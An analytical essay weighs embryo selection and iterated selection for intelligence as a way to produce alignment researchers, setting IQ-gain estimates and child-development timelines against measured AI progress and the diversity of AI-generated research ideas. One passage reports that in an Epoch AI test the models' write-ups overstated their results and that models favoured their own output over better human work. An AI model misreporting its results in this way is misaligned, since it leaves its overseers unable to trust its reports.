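People can already buy embryo selection. After IVF produces several embryos, a laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each. Software adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants into a *polygenic score*, which predicts the future child's IQ or risk of disease. Doctors then implant the embryo with the best score. The review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* notes that IVF patients in some countries can get such screening for diseases. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* dates the first birth after selection on several traits to mid-2020.

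Repeated selection would fit many generations into a few years. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, cross these to make new embryos, and start again. *Iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with first describing the current version of the technique, in 2009. Nobody can yet reliably make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Around 2017, Gwern put the technique more than ten years away, perhaps decades, and guessed that the first embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million.

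Scientists have edited single genes in human embryos, and a few edited children are now growing up. Editing for intelligence is much harder because each variant adds so little. Researchers also often know that a variant is more common in people with high IQs without knowing whether it raises IQ, and editing it would only help if it does. *How to Make Superbabies* imagines engineered children able to do Nobel-level science. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight is less optimistic. He says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away", though his company sells embryo selection and so has an interest in promoting it.

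Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. The online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has a reading list that includes an argument that adults could edit genes in their own brains, and some speculation about brain-computer interfaces. Doctors have implanted such interfaces in paralysed patients, but nobody has used either method to make a healthy person more intelligent.

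Benson-Tilsen doubts that adult methods would be quicker. Geneticists can learn which variants matter from millions of living people, but someone who alters an adult's brain may wait a year for a single result. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe but reveal little about whether it would raise human intelligence. Adult brains have also lost much of their flexibility, and any treatment has to get past the skull or the blood-brain barrier. He expects the research to take decades. But he says he would probably drop his current work to join an adult project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

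### How much does embryo selection raise IQ?

A short formula gives the average gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score:

expected gain = E(n) × r × s

E(n) is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand. Among siblings, r is the correlation between the score and IQ, and s is the standard deviation of IQ.

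*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) gave the first well-known estimate. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated 10 million couples, took s to be 7.5 points, and got an average gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. That gain is 1.54 × 7.5, so r must be 1. The estimate therefore assumes a perfect score, which nobody had.

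In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) simulated the embryos that pairs of genomes from 919 young Greek men could produce. They ranked the embryos using an existing polygenic score, which explained 4.3% of the variation in the men's cognitive ability. The top-scoring embryo of ten had a predicted IQ about 3 points above the average embryo's. With five embryos, a more typical number for one round of IVF, the gain was about 2.5 points.

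Scores have improved since then. The developers of a commercial score tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British medical database. It had a correlation of 0.36 with the siblings' results on a reasoning test with only 13 questions. People who took the test twice often got different results. After correcting for this and adding a smaller American sample, the developers estimated a correlation of 0.45 with underlying ability.

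That figure can be used to estimate the IQ gain from choosing among embryos. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population. If siblings' IQs have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation among siblings is 15 × √0.5, or 10.6. The expected gain from ten embryos is then 1.54 × 0.45 × 10.6, or about 7.3 points. From five embryos it is about 5.5. A reader of Aporia, an online magazine, also got about 7 points for ten embryos from Herasight's own calculator.

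Some critics think 7 points is too high. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the ceiling at about 6 from ten embryos, even with the best possible score of this kind. It relies on a large sibling study that found common variants could explain at most 14% of the differences in IQ test results within families.

| Estimate | Kind of score | Gain from the best of ten embryos |
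|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | Perfect | 11.5 points |
| Gwern | Best possible, judging by data from unrelated people | 9 |
| The Infinitesimal | Best possible, judging by data from siblings | 6 |
| Karavani and colleagues | Real, 2019 | 3 |
| Developers of the commercial score | Real, corrected for errors in the test | 7 |

The last figure seems to exceed the critic's ceiling mostly because of the correction for test unreliability. Without it, the commercial score explains about 13% of the differences between siblings, just under the 14% limit. If the tests behind that limit were equally unreliable, the same correction would raise the ceiling to about 8 points. The correction is reasonable for parents who care about ability rather than a test result. The developers' secrecy about their scoring method is a better reason for caution, because nobody else can check how well it predicts.

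Few couples would get the full gain, because many patients start with fewer than ten embryos, and some embryos don't survive freezing or fail to implant. When Gwern modelled these losses for two real groups of patients, the gain from the best score of 2016 fell from about 3 points to 0.39 and 0.68. If the same share of the 7.3 points were lost, one or two points would remain. Parents may also care more about health than IQ, and the embryo with the highest predicted IQ is seldom also the healthiest. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that selecting for several traits reduces the gain in each.

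The result for any one child is also very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues considered average parents and a future score that explained 15% of the variation in IQ. The highest-scoring of ten embryos would have an expected IQ of 106, but with a 95% range of about 88 to 125 and roughly a one-in-four chance of an IQ below the population average.

A small gain in average IQ has a larger proportional effect on the number of people with very high IQs. Among 100,000 ordinary children, about 135 would have IQs above 145, and if selection raised the whole group by 7 points, about 565 would. But if only one in 22,000 people that intelligent works on alignment, as in the earlier example based on Dai's figure, about five million children would have to go through selection to produce one extra alignment researcher above 145. Better recruiting could raise that rate enormously, but it could also do so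 among people who are already adults.

A single round of embryo selection would not produce anyone a step or two beyond Einstein, since even a thousand embryos would only about double the gain from ten. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal would need something like repeated selection. If every round added 7 IQ points and took six months, seven rounds would add about 50 points in three and a half years. But later rounds would add less as the embryos became more alike, and nobody knows what such a large change would do to a person.

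### When would they be old enough?

A child from an embryo chosen in early 2027 would turn 20 in late 2047 and might finish a doctorate in about 2054. If repeated selection became possible in 2037, the first children born from it would turn 20 in the early 2060s. An exceptional teenager might contribute sooner, but Benson-Tilsen allows at least 15 to 20 years for enhanced children to start contributing. He accepts that if human-level AI arrives within 15 years, genetic enhancement will be almost useless for preventing a disaster.

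He first replies that nobody should be confident it will. He thinks current AI systems get most of their abilities from copying the products of human thought, and that people are still far better at learning from a few examples and inventing new concepts. If so, rapid progress on tasks with plenty of human examples doesn't show that developers have the ideas they need for other tasks.

He also argues that enhancement can be worth speeding up even if it will probably come too late. Suppose that powerful AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and that enhanced people would remove the danger 50 years from now. Bringing that forward to year 40 saves the world if AI arrives between years 40 and 50, which has a probability of 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%. If the yearly chance is 10%, that probability is still about 1%.

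At 20% a year, it drops to about 0.01%. But a yearly chance that changes over time better represents someone who expects AI soon and knows they could be wrong. Suppose they are 90% sure AI will arrive within 15 years, and otherwise expect a 5% chance each year after that. The ten-year speed-up is then worth about 1.1%. So even a fairly confident belief in short timelines doesn't defeat Benson-Tilsen's argument. Doubts about enhancement weaken it much more, because his calculation assumes that enhancement works. If enhanced people had only a one-in-ten chance of removing the danger, the 1.1% would fall to 0.11%, and even that assumes someone could bring their arrival forward by a whole decade.

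He also replies that governments can't keep a pause in AI development going forever, so somebody has to use the time to make the world safer for when it ends. If enhancement is the only long-term answer, speeding it up by a year is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal, which starts with a shutdown. The wait for enhanced researchers isn't a decisive objection to a plan like theirs, but the shutdown would have to last until at least the 2050s.

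It might have to last much longer. One critic of Benson-Tilsen points out that geneticists have measured the effects of variants in ordinary people, and these effects may not add up when hundreds of favourable variants are combined. Side effects could take decades to appear. A cautious programme would let a first group grow up before going further, which adds another 20 years. Benson-Tilsen thinks the existing data make this unnecessary, because billions of people already carry these variants in different combinations. This argument is convincing for modest changes, but hardly anyone alive carries the combinations that would make a person much more intelligent than Einstein. The same critic fears a repeat of the eugenics movement, which forcibly sterilised people in the name of better heredity. Benson-Tilsen wants parents to make the choices without government involvement, but public fear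 of eugenics could still slow the research.

### How quickly are AI systems improving?

METR, which tests AI systems, measures a model's progress by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in a little under two years, when a child from an embryo chosen in early 2027 would be about one year old.

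The trend may not continue, and the measurements are rough. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's tasks are also well defined and easy to check, unlike much real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in practice. The length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time at OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicted.

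An enhanced embryo would take so long to become a researcher that AI systems might do the research first even if the trend is badly wrong. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every three years, ten times more slowly than the trend, models would still reach tasks that take a person a working year in about 2045, when the child was 17. An earlier METR model predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

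AI progress may be speeding up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't judge how long the acceleration could last.

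AI systems' results on open-ended research are less impressive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

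Epoch AI then tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

These are the weaknesses that would matter most for the conceptual parts of alignment. But they are weaknesses of models from 2026, and enhanced researchers would have to compete with models from the late 2040s. One person who replied to Benson-Tilsen expects AI systems to build their own successors from the early 2030s but still learn new skills slowly. For some years, people might then be quicker than AI systems to find the next big insight. Those people would be unenhanced adults, since any enhanced children would still be at primary school.

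### Do AI researchers all have the same ideas?

If AI systems do the research first, they may share blind spots too, especially if a company runs thousands of copies of one model.

METR has tested AI on a contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The test was hard because people had already made dozens of improvements and used up the easy ideas. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six AI models started from a recent record, with up to $10,000 each to spend. The two best made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. The person who runs the contest thought that about 70% of the AI models' ideas were usable in principle but that many weren't very original, though one clever optimisation impressed him. Ideas are easier to check in this contest than in alignment, because timing the training shows whether they work.

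In a 2024 experiment by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, expert reviewers judged a language model's research ideas more novel, on average, than those of human researchers. But when the model produced 4,000 ideas on one topic, only about 200 were distinct. If each distinct idea had a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem, 4,000 distinct ideas would give a 98% chance that at least one works, while 200 would give only 18%. A funder who read only a few of the ideas would be unlikely to notice the repetition. The novelty ratings also proved a poor guide to quality. In a 2025 follow-up, researchers spent months carrying out some of the ideas, and the ratings of the AI's ideas then fell more than those of the human ones.

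People repeat each other too. About 90% of the entries to the ELK contest fell into a few groups of similar proposals, and nobody has asked 4,000 people for ideas on the same topic to see how many are distinct. The AI figure is good evidence that running more copies of that model brought quickly diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that people would have done better. The model is also more than two years old.

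Changing the prompt seems to make a model's ideas more varied. In another 2024 study, Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Christian Terwiesch asked GPT-4 for ideas for cheap products that students might buy. Its ideas were less varied than those of a group of people, but the gap nearly closed when the prompt told GPT-4 to work in steps and make its ideas bold and different. Product ideas are easier to vary than theories of alignment, though. A prompt can make a model search further among the concepts it has, but may not supply one it lacks.

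Using models from several companies may be a weaker safeguard than it seems. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, so mixing companies helps a little. But the larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies had built them. If that also holds for alignment, the most useful models would be the worst at catching one another's errors. Epoch AI's finding that models preferred their own output to better human work suggests a similar problem when an AI judges research.

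AI may also narrow what human scientists study. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans examined 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% smaller. Hao and his colleagues think AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data, which is a form of streetlighting. Most of the AI-assisted papers used older kinds of machine learning, and scientists who adopt new tools early may differ from their colleagues in other ways. A large rise in output could also easily make up for a 5% narrowing. In alignment, AI would probably draw people towards problems that a computer can score.

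One advantage of AI researchers over human ones, as a source of variety, is that developers control what they read. Nobody can make a person forget the field's standard essays, but a developer could train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes those essays. Both could then try to break the same flawed alignment schemes. If the model that hadn't read the essays kept finding flaws that the other overlooked, that would be the clearest evidence so far that the field's standard reading makes researchers miss problems. The experiment would be expensive, but it would take months rather than twenty years.
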